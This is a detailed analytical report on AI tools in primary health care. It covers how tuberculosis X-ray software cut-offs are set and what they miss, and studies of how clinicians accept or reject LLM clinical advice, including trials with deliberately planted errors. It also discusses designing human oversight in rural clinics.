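The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, so the software had to flag no more than about 35% of them. At a cut-off of 25 it flagged 37.5%. After two weeks the team raised the cut-off to 28.

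Eight months later it raised the cut-off again, to 32, because the team decided that too few people scoring from 28 to 31 had tested positive to justify the tests. Referrals had stayed within the laboratory's limit, so capacity was no longer the reason. In the team's data on 340 confirmed cases, the change would have saved 402 tests and missed seven people with TB, or one for every 57 tests saved.

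Staff had at first resisted any loss of sensitivity, but they became more comfortable once they could see the positive results at each score. Some argued that a person with TB whose symptoms persisted would come back. The programme also took sputum from anyone with symptoms, whatever the score. This is a sensible protection, but it doesn't help people without symptoms, who made up 57% of those with TB in the South African data.

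The maker's recommended cut-off of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340, or 26%, and Carnimeo and colleagues considered that unacceptable. (The 15.5% in their discussion counts only the people lost between 50 and 60.)

The manufacturer's recommended cut-off is unclear. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* (Carvalho, Silva and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work for the manufacturer, lists three settings for version 7.1: 30 for high sensitivity, 50 as an intermediate point and 70 for high specificity. Scott and colleagues give the recommendation as 50 for the same version. A programme that says it followed the manufacturer's advice could have used any of the three settings.

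In Uganda, by contrast, the screening team lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 and then 0.1 within five months, partly because it had tests to spare for research. If a programme's cut-off depends on how many samples its laboratory can process, buying more testing machines (the Manila programme bought two) is also a way to miss fewer people.

### The people nobody tests

Estimates of missed cases have a common weakness, which is that programmes rarely test the people whom the software clears. In Uganda, 43,886 people scored below 0.1, and the team did not ask them for sputum. Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them had TB:

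| Assumed share with TB among people scoring below 0.1 | Sensitivity at cut-off 0.1 | Sensitivity at cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
| 0.3% | 74.5% | 65.6% |

They preferred 0.1%, and a Ugandan study that tested everyone gives that figure some support. The higher figure is the estimated rate for the whole country. The difference between the two, two people in every thousand, determines whether the software catches nine in ten sick people or three in four.

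Specificity also depends on who is studied. At about 90% sensitivity, the specificity estimate was 83.6% in the Ugandan study and 44.9% in the South African one. The studies tested different products, but they also used different comparison groups. Sung and colleagues included everyone screened, most of whom had normal X-rays. Scott and colleagues drew their healthy group from people who had already shown a symptom, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray, and the software is more likely to flag such people wrongly. A county that screens everyone may therefore need fewer laboratory tests than the South African table suggests. The Ugandan result could meet WHO's minimum target for a high-sensitivity screening test, which is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, while the South African one falls short.

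A programme can reduce the uncertainty by testing a random sample of the people it clears, but the sample has to be large. By the rule of three, even if 1,000 tests all came back negative, a rate of missed cases of up to 0.3% would still be possible, which is the pessimistic assumption in the table. A laboratory test costs about $17 in South Africa, so testing 1,000 people would cost about $17,000. That is a lot for one district but very little for a national programme about to screen hundreds of thousands of people with the same cut-off.

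### HIV, earlier tuberculosis and age

A cut-off that is safe for most people can also be unsafe for some groups. Scott and colleagues compared groups using the area under the curve, the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen person with TB a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The area was 0.85 for people without HIV and 0.76 for people with it. It was also lower in people who had previously had TB (0.77, against 0.84 in those who had not) and in people over 55 (0.76, against 0.85 in younger people).

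The gap can be much wider where HIV is advanced. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* covers 238 patients at a specialist clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, which applied the national cut-off of 0.5. Clinicians diagnosed TB in 116 of them, but the software had flagged only 58 of those. Some diagnoses were made without laboratory proof, so a few may have been wrong. But the software scored 43 of the 116 patients' X-rays as normal. Even if the clinic had also tested everyone in the middle category, "abnormal" but not suggestive of TB, it would have caught just 63% of the 116. When half the patients have TB, as they did here, a clinic has little reason to use software to decide who gets tested.

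Earlier TB also makes it harder to set a cut-off, because old lung damage can look like new disease. Of the 724 people in the Ugandan study with a history of TB, 48% scored 0.5 or more, compared with 5% of all participants. Raising the cut-off for this group could miss people whose disease had returned, because they were also more likely than others to have a positive laboratory result.

A person with a high score and a negative laboratory test may still have TB or develop it later. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB, for a median of 4.6 years. Among those the software flagged but whose routine sputum test was negative, more than 30% later received a TB diagnosis, either from more thorough sputum tests or during the follow-up. A programme with enough staff should call these people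 back.

The evidence for children is poor, and WHO does not recommend the software for anyone under 15. Carvalho and colleagues tested CAD4TB on 179 patients aged 14 or under at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. With a cut-off of about 54, it detected 52% of the 25 with laboratory-confirmed TB. They report that an earlier study in the Gambia found a sensitivity of only 19%. Retraining on children's X-rays helped in South Africa, but not enough to reach WHO's minimum.

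The formula used to set the Brazilian cut-off also contains a value judgement that is easy to miss. Carvalho and colleagues chose the cut-off with Youden's index, which finds the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. But most parents would accept several needless tests to avoid one missed case of a disease that can kill a small child.

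The child in the invented case had pneumonia, so TB software would not have protected them. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists as a drawback that the software cannot detect lung diseases other than TB. A county that buys it still needs another way to recognise pneumonia in children.

Some researchers propose separate cut-offs for different groups. Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which 2% of people would have a positive laboratory result, so that the programme would run about 50 tests for each case found at that score. The score was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. A man of 25 who scored 0.5 would therefore get a test and a woman of 50 who scored 0.8 would not, because his risk is higher despite his lower score. With specificity held the same, the separate cut-offs raised sensitivity slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. The programme would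 have to be ready to explain to the woman why the rule excluded her.

### New versions, poor images and lost patients

A cut-off applies only to one version of one product. The Stop TB Partnership warns that a score of 30 from one product does not indicate the same likelihood of TB as a score of 30 from another, and that versions of the same product can also differ. Before the Manila programme started, experts told the team that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower cut-off than version 6. A clinic that installs an update and keeps its old cut-off may therefore start missing more people with TB. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author at WHO, recommends that programmes record the version they use and recheck the cut-off after any substantial update.

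WHO advises monitoring the share of X-rays that the software reads as abnormal. This needs no laboratory or radiologist, so even a small programme can do it every week. A sudden change suggests that the software, the X-ray machine or the mix of people being screened has changed.

Image quality matters too, as Google learned in Thailand in the late 2010s with software that looked for eye damage from diabetes. The system was accurate in tests, but in working clinics poor lighting spoiled some photographs and slow connections delayed results. Agyei lists diabetic eye screening in Thailand among her documented cases where responsibility for a clinical AI system was at issue. A TB programme likewise needs a rule for people whose X-ray gives no usable score, because sending them home treats a missing score as a negative one. In Uganda, 542 eligible people had no X-ray result on record.

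Even with a good image and a well-chosen cut-off, a case goes unconfirmed if the person never gets the laboratory test. In Delhi the software flagged 18,377 people, and 1,511 of them did not complete the follow-up test. If TB was as common among them as among those who completed the test, about 79 cases went unconfirmed. A programme in that position might find more people with TB by following up those it has already flagged than by lowering the cut-off.

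## Measuring whether staff catch the machine's errors

When TB software wrongly clears someone, that person usually goes home before a clinician can object. A decision-support tool like AI Consult gives staff more chance to correct errors, because a clinical officer reads its advice before deciding what to do. How well this protects patients depends on how often officers reject bad advice and whether they still act on good advice. Researchers have measured both, in clinics and with written cases.

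### How much harmful advice gets through

The simplest model multiplies two numbers:

- harmful advice that gets through = rate of harmful advice × share of it that staff accept

If a tool gives harmful advice in 10% of visits and staff accept half of it, they accept harmful advice in 5% of visits. A better AI model reduces how often the tool gives harmful advice, while human oversight can reduce only how often staff accept it.

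*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives both numbers for real visits to 16 Penda clinics between July and September 2024. At the time, the clinics used an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these visits, comparing the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

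The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). The advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of those visits (58%), in full in 25 and in part in 42. The formula gives 7.8% × 58%, or about 4.6% of the visits reviewed. Clinicians kept the harmful advice out of the notes in the other 48 visits, so they caught roughly four in ten errors. The 58% is based on few cases, and the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 67%.

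Results were similar for children under five. The tool gave harmful advice in 24 of their 350 visits, and the advice ended up in the final notes in 16 of those, again 4.6% of the 350.

The panel counted omissions as harmful too. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a dangerous illness that the clinician should have considered (37 cases). The failure to mention pneumonia in the invented case would count as an omission, provided the officer's notes gave some reason to suspect it.

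The tool also made 118 visits safer by removing a risk already present in the clinician's notes, completely in 67 visits and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes all 118 as complete.) Harmful advice got through in 67 visits, which matches the number of complete removals by coincidence, so the tool made 51 more visits safer than it made more dangerous. But this count treats every error as equally serious, and one missed case of sepsis could outweigh many corrected doses of cough medicine.

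Harmful advice in the notes also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was injured. *From model failure to system harm* uses these Kenyan figures to argue that safety monitoring should separately track harmful output, its acceptance by clinicians, and what happens to patients. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and safety reports of patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice and found no injuries. This is reassuring, but such records can miss a patient who went to another hospital or never came back.

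The two numbers in the formula may also affect each other. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful advice to 3.9%, but officers come to trust it so much that they accept all of its advice. Harmful advice would then get through in 3.9% of visits, only slightly below 4.6%. These figures are invented, but because acceptance may rise in this way, a county that switches to a better model should measure it again.

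### What the final notes prove about cause

The evidence does not show that the tool led clinicians astray in the 67 visits. The review had no comparison group without the tool, and nobody knows what the clinicians were planning before they clicked the button. A clinician who had already decided on an antibiotic but had not yet typed it would look as if she had taken the idea from the tool.

The investigators re-examined the 37 cases that the panel had classed as major safety concerns. Many were matters of judgement, and a single panel member had contributed ten of them. In most, the clinician had already written a wrong test or treatment in her notes, and the tool endorsed it rather than proposing a new one.

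This complicates the paper's finding that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice (or 25%, 118 of 480, counting only the visits in which the panel said helpful advice was available). Part of the gap may reflect inertia rather than a preference for bad advice. Following beneficial advice meant changing the notes, and in 62% of visits clinicians made no changes in response to the tool. An error the tool endorsed, however, can reach the final notes even if the clinician does nothing.

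A tool that endorses a clinician's mistake has still failed, since a second check is of little use if it repeats the first person's error. A model that reads only the clinician's notes is prone to this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this problem.

The review left out visits in which the clinician never asked for advice, just over half the total. It also included only the first response when a clinician asked more than once. The current version of AI Consult reviews every visit automatically, so the 58% may not apply to it.

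A county could make the same calculation from its own records, but it would need to keep a copy of the notes as they stood before each piece of advice. It would also need a large sample. At Penda's rate, a review of 300 visits would find about 23 pieces of harmful advice, and the estimated share that staff accepted would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Errors planted on purpose

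Researchers have to control who receives bad advice to find out whether it causes bad decisions. A team in Lahore did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

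Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from GPT-4o available for each. Half the physicians were offered unaltered advice, while the other half were offered advice in which the team had planted serious errors for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and all the physicians could consult their usual reference sources. Three physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against each, and the next steps proposed.

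Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

Reading a wrong answer probably lowered scores by more than these averages show. If the score covers all six cases and the fall came only from the three with errors, scores in those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the rest did not see the wrong answers.

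The trial shows that a model's errors can still mislead physicians after this training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. One likely reason the physicians were still misled is that knowing a model makes mistakes does not tell them which answers are wrong. Recognizing a wrong answer takes medical knowledge about the case, and physicians are most likely to ask for advice when they lack that knowledge. The team has since reported that warning cues beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

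The trial also had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and does not show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. In a separate trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on average, against 43% for those with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the research took place. The two trials' results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that relying on the model improves physicians' performance greatly when it is right and harms it greatly when it is wrong.

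A clinical officer in Kenya has less training and less time than these physicians. They had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, while the median consultation in the Kenyan trial took 11 minutes, including time spent with the patient. But half of the cases in one group contained a planted error, far more than the 7.8% of visits with harmful advice at Penda. The high error rate might have made the physicians more suspicious than an officer who has seen only sensible advice all week.

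### Real patients in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM with 660 real patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma but train mainly for outreach and basic care. After seeing each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read the model's feedback and revised the plan.

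To protect patients, nobody carried out either of the worker's plans. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, the same physician rated both plans without being told which one came after the feedback. Because the team had each worker's written plan from before the feedback, it could see exactly what the worker changed, which was not always possible in the Kenyan review.

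After the feedback, the workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The changes did not bring the workers' plans much closer to the physicians'. The model recommended about 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify each recommendation by whether following it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. By this classification, 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% had no clear effect.

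Workers followed 34% of the recommendations overall. Dividing the recommendations followed by those given shows how little they discriminated:

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

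The overall figures are close to what random choice would produce. But workers did show some judgement about medicines and patient advice, and almost none about tests. This could be because they knew more about medicines, or because an extra test seems harmless. A county that measures only the overall rate would miss this difference.

Laboratory results support the finding of poor performance on tests. After feedback, workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each came back positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model had correctly recommended confirming malaria with a test before treating it. The worker removed the test and kept the medicine. That patient did have malaria, so the plan would have worked by luck, but the example shows that a person can also introduce an error while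 acting on sound advice.

### When reviewers on paper see more improvement

The on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the plans written before feedback. After feedback, the share was less than one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a necessary medicine. The evidence that fewer plans had the potential for severe harm was borderline, but this reduction would matter if a larger study confirmed it.

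Academic physicians later reviewed the notes of 59 patients whose plans the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or as much changed by the feedback. The academic physicians judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients showed a fall of 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

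Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risk, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. Abaluck and colleagues could not determine which group was right.

The choice of judge affects the result. The Kenyan panel credited the tool with removing 118 risks, but its doctors saw those risks only in the records of patients they had never met. A physician who examined those patients might have given a different number.

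The Kano results also have limits. The physician's plan is a reasonable standard, but physicians make mistakes too. The workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so some may have taken less care than with a real prescription. But the team had warned them that the feedback could be wrong and told them to adopt only what they agreed with, which is more encouragement to be sceptical than most clinic staff get.

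The workers' reports during visits would not have revealed the problem. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but when asked at the end of their time in the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that it had made errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant filling in an explanation, which may have put them off. A low number of complaints from staff is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

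### Good advice ignored

Clinicians can also fail patients by ignoring correct advice. In the Kenyan review, clinicians left the notes unchanged in 362 visits where the tool had offered helpful guidance about a risk.

In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues had their panel of family physicians examine 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 71.6%.

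That last figure might suggest that officers were overriding the tool on a large scale. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show that outright refusals were the smaller part of it:

| What the officer did | Visits | Decisions the panel judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified decisions came from officers who followed only some of an alert's recommendations. An alert about a feverish child might suggest counting breaths, testing for malaria and arranging a follow-up visit, and the officer might only count breaths. The panel did not observe the visits, and the officers may have had good reasons, such as a parent who could not pay for a test or had to leave. An unjustified decision did not necessarily harm the patient. But a county that counts only outright overrides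 would miss about two-thirds of the decisions the panel found unjustified.

The diagram also shows that officers fully followed 9 of the 42 alerts the panel considered unsafe and partly followed 16, so 25 (60%) influenced care. The sample is small, but the share is close to the 58% in the earlier review, even though the tool had changed a great deal in between.

Clinicians sometimes ignore a tool's good advice because it has given them bad advice before. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* drew on the views of 42 Penda staff, who reported losing confidence in the tool when its answers did not suit their clinics, for instance when it recommended a drug they could not get. Irrelevant suggestions, even harmless ones, can therefore lead staff to ignore a later warning that matters.

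Distrust of computer advice is common elsewhere too. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies, people overrode an algorithm even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. In one randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and only 76% with it, although the model alone scored 92%.

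Clinical officers may respond differently from physicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* cites a Google study with simulated patients in which nurse practitioners and physician associates, working with an AI system, appeared to do better than more highly trained doctors. Overconfidence seems to have held the doctors back. If officers are less inclined to distrust the tool, they may benefit more from its good advice but also accept more of its errors.

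### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Some tools now cite sources for their answers so that clinicians can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 written questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the tool's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answers.

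With the tool, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

Most of the harm occurred when the tool's wrong answers looked well supported. When physicians had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Apparent support also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice (77% versus 34%).

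These numbers are small, and they do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians decided which citations counted as support, and someone who already finds an answer persuasive may read its sources more generously. But a citation does not guarantee a careful check, even by a specialist who has just been asked to read it. A clinical officer with the next patient waiting is unlikely to read the source at all.

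### Four studies on one scale

The formula needs the share of bad advice that staff accept. A similar figure for good advice shows whether they can tell the two apart. Four of the studies allow both to be calculated:

| Study | Setting | Bad advice accepted | Good advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* | Real patients and real treatment | 67 of 115 (58%) | 118 of 480 (25%) |
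| Agweyu and colleagues, red alerts | Real patients and real treatment | 25 of 42 (60%) | 712 of 918 (78%) |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Real patients, plans not carried out | 34% | 37% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Written questions | 17 of 48 (35%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |

The definitions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The first row counts good advice only if it reduced a risk, while the second counts any alert that the officer followed at least in part. That probably explains much of the gap between 25% and 78%. In Kano, "good" means closer to one physician's plan, and the dermatology questions each had a single correct answer.

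Still, no group rejected nearly all of the bad advice. Dermatology physicians were the best at telling good advice from bad, and they were answering questions in their own field with no patient in the room. The health workers in Kano, whose situation is closest to that of a rural clinic, accepted good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

Written cases let researchers plant errors safely, but, as in desk tests, all the relevant facts are already on the page. In a clinic, advice may arrive before the officer has finished gathering them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from consultations as they unfold. The Lahore trial is therefore strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it gives little indication of how often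 this happens to clinical officers.

### Why people miss the errors

Automation bias is older than LLMs. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Researchers have measured the effect many times but know less about its causes. Four explanations seem relevant to a small clinic, though the evidence for them is uneven.

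**Workload.** Staff need time to read the advice as well as check it. Eight of 18 health workers in Kano found the feedback too wordy, even though the team had instructed the model to be concise. A hurried officer probably checks less, but none of these studies varied the workload to see whether acceptance of the advice changed. The physicians in the Lahore trial were misled even with no patients waiting, so shorter queues might help but not solve the problem.

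An LLM can express a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, without the hesitation or vagueness that usually shows a colleague is unsure. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". It is a plausible explanation for why staff miss errors, but none of these studies tested it. A proper test would give clinicians the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy wording. The Lahore trial varied the content of the advice but not its style, so it cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of wrong advice.

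An officer working alone may have only the tool to consult, and if it has endorsed her mistake, she has no independent opinion to check it against. The tool did endorse errors at Penda, but nobody there compared officers working alone with officers who had a colleague nearby. Even at the smaller clinic in Kano, staff could reach a physician by video at any time. The effect of isolation is therefore inferred, not measured, though isolation seems unlikely to make errors easier to catch.

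**Staff may take the tool's silence as reassurance.** This explanation matters most for the invented case, in which there was no bad advice to reject. The best evidence comes from other kinds of tool. In reader studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Some systems hide their advice when the model is unsure, to avoid misleading anyone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but increased false negatives, sick people whom clinicians judged healthy. Clinicians may have treated a blank screen as good news, though they might have missed those patients without any AI too.

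Nobody seems to have measured whether the green check mark in AI Consult leads clinicians to miss errors they would otherwise catch. The first Penda study found diagnostic errors in about a fifth of visits where the tool's last signal was green, but it did not measure how many of those errors clinicians would have caught without the signal. The study may already have the data to estimate this, because the tool also ran in the comparison group, where clinicians could not see its output. Researchers could take visits in which the first signal was green and compare the errors of clinicians who saw it with those of clinicians who did not. If those who saw it missed more, the green mark would be part of the cause.

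Incomplete notes are another source of error, and Abaluck and colleagues tested their effect. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's fuller one and generated the model's feedback again. Recommendations about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's plan, but the total number of helpful recommendations hardly changed. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's, so even with better notes, staff would have plenty of bad advice to catch.

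### Loss of skill

Even an officer who checks the tool carefully today may become worse at catching its errors. To catch an error, she has to be able to reach the right diagnosis herself, and she may lose that ability if the tool makes the diagnoses for her.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after doctors began using AI routinely, they found such a growth in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4%. The drop is large, but it comes from a single before-and-after study, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of it. The review classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

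It is uncertain how far this applies to clinical officers. Spotting a growth on a video screen is a different skill from working out why a child has a fever. A tool that explains its warnings might even teach an officer something, especially if she has had little training since her diploma. The risk for a newly qualified officer is that she may never learn to manage without the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, but their trial enrolled patients for less than three months and was not designed to detect such a loss. Detecting it would require testing officers without the tool before they start using it and again a year or two later. This matters for rural clinics because their officers must work without the tool whenever the internet connection fails.

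## Designing the human check

Neither training nor warnings stopped the health workers in these studies from accepting bad advice, so telling officers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. A county has more control over when the officer sees the advice, what she must do before closing a visit, and who reviews the case afterwards.

### What the rules expect of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

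These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the European Commission has also proposed making medical device law the main framework for such products, so the details could change again. These rules do not bind a Kenyan county, though a vendor that also sells in Europe may build one product for both markets.

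UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers far more countries but is not legally binding. It states that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI" and that people should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment.

Both texts favour what lawyers call a human in the loop, a person who can step in at each decision. In a hospital, that person is usually a medical expert. Clinics without doctors use the tool because they have no such expert, so some legal scholars consider the requirement impractical there. They would shift much of the oversight to the state, which would certify tools before clinics use them. They base this proposal on everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress.

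That is a good argument against banning a tool wherever there is no doctor to supervise it, but a weaker one for doing without a check in the clinic, because a regulator cannot know whether anyone counted a particular child's breaths. The state may not oversee the tool either. Kenya's device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

### What a lone officer can supply

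The rules are written for an overseer who has time to think, but a clinical officer has about 11 minutes to question and examine the patient, write the notes and read any advice. In the first Penda study, AI Consult returned 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, an average of between seven and eight per visit, although many were only green check marks.

The rules also depend on the overseer being able to tell when the tool is wrong, but the county buys the tool because its officers sometimes miss things. Unlike the model, though, an officer can see the patient. She may not know the rarer causes of a fever, but she can notice that a child described in the notes as "alert" has become drowsy. A good check therefore has her examine the patient again rather than argue against the software's conclusion.

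The clinician formally has full authority to reject the tool's advice, but her employer can make that uncomfortable. Korom and colleagues describe how Penda showed each clinician how often she left red alerts unresolved and how she ranked against her colleagues. This helped persuade staff to act on good alerts, but it also gave them a reason to comply with bad ones. A clinician who rightly wants to refer a child against the tool's advice also needs an ambulance to transport the child.

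### Diagnosis first, advice second

Requiring the officer to record a diagnosis before she sees the tool's can help protect her judgement. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group had the AI's analysis from the start. The other group answered alone, pasted their answers into the tool, read its analysis and then kept or revised what they had written.

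Physicians scored 75% on average with ordinary reference sources, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI as a first opinion. The three-point gap between seeing the AI's answer first and seeing it second could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

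This seems to count against committing first. However, the AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea, and the team planted no errors. The trial therefore gives little information about what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when an independent diagnosis matters most. The second opinion raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

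The model also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when it answered first, and in 48% when it saw the physician's list first. Instructions to disregard the physician's answer did not fully prevent this. A county that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the record system withhold the officer's diagnosis until the model has produced its own. AI Consult instead reads her diagnosis to criticise it.

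People who commit to an answer before seeing the tool's advice can still be misled by it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. But answering first also leaves a record of what the officer thought before the tool could influence her, which the review of harmful advice at Penda lacked.

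### Showing how reliable the advice is

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Lahore team gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The team had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues beside the advice. One was the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a coloured signal based on how confident three different LLMs were in that piece of advice.

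According to the trial's registered plan, red meant their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the cues add little reading. But the true effect could be quite small, and the trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked. Three models may also share a weakness and mark the same wrong answer green, signalling high confidence. The extra models also raise running costs and need a connection that a rural clinic may not have.

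A clinic that added these cues to AI Consult would also have two sets of colours with different meanings. Red in AI Consult means that the officer's notes may contain a dangerous mistake, but in the Lahore design it means that the AI's advice may be wrong. An officer who confused the two would distrust AI Consult's red warnings, which are the ones she most needs to follow.

### Alerts only when something looks wrong

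AI Consult interrupts the officer only with red alerts, to save her attention. If she changes an entry in response to one, the model runs again, and the colour may change to yellow or green. If the last response in any category, such as the diagnosis or the treatment, is still red, Penda counts the visit as "left in red". In early testing, acknowledging one alert set off another review and sometimes another alert, until engineers fixed this.

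Penda first considered running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. This would have interrupted the officer less, but by then she had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The alerts changed what clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool ended about 20% of visits with a red alert unresolved, compared with 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts. Among visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors, about twice the reduction across all visits. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first review also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning.

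How much time the tool adds to a visit matters greatly in a busy clinic, but it is uncertain. Korom and colleagues report a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have become quicker with practice, or the two studies may have measured consultations differently.

Graded alerts also fail when the model misses the problem, as in the invented case, because there is no alert, and more officer time cannot fix that.

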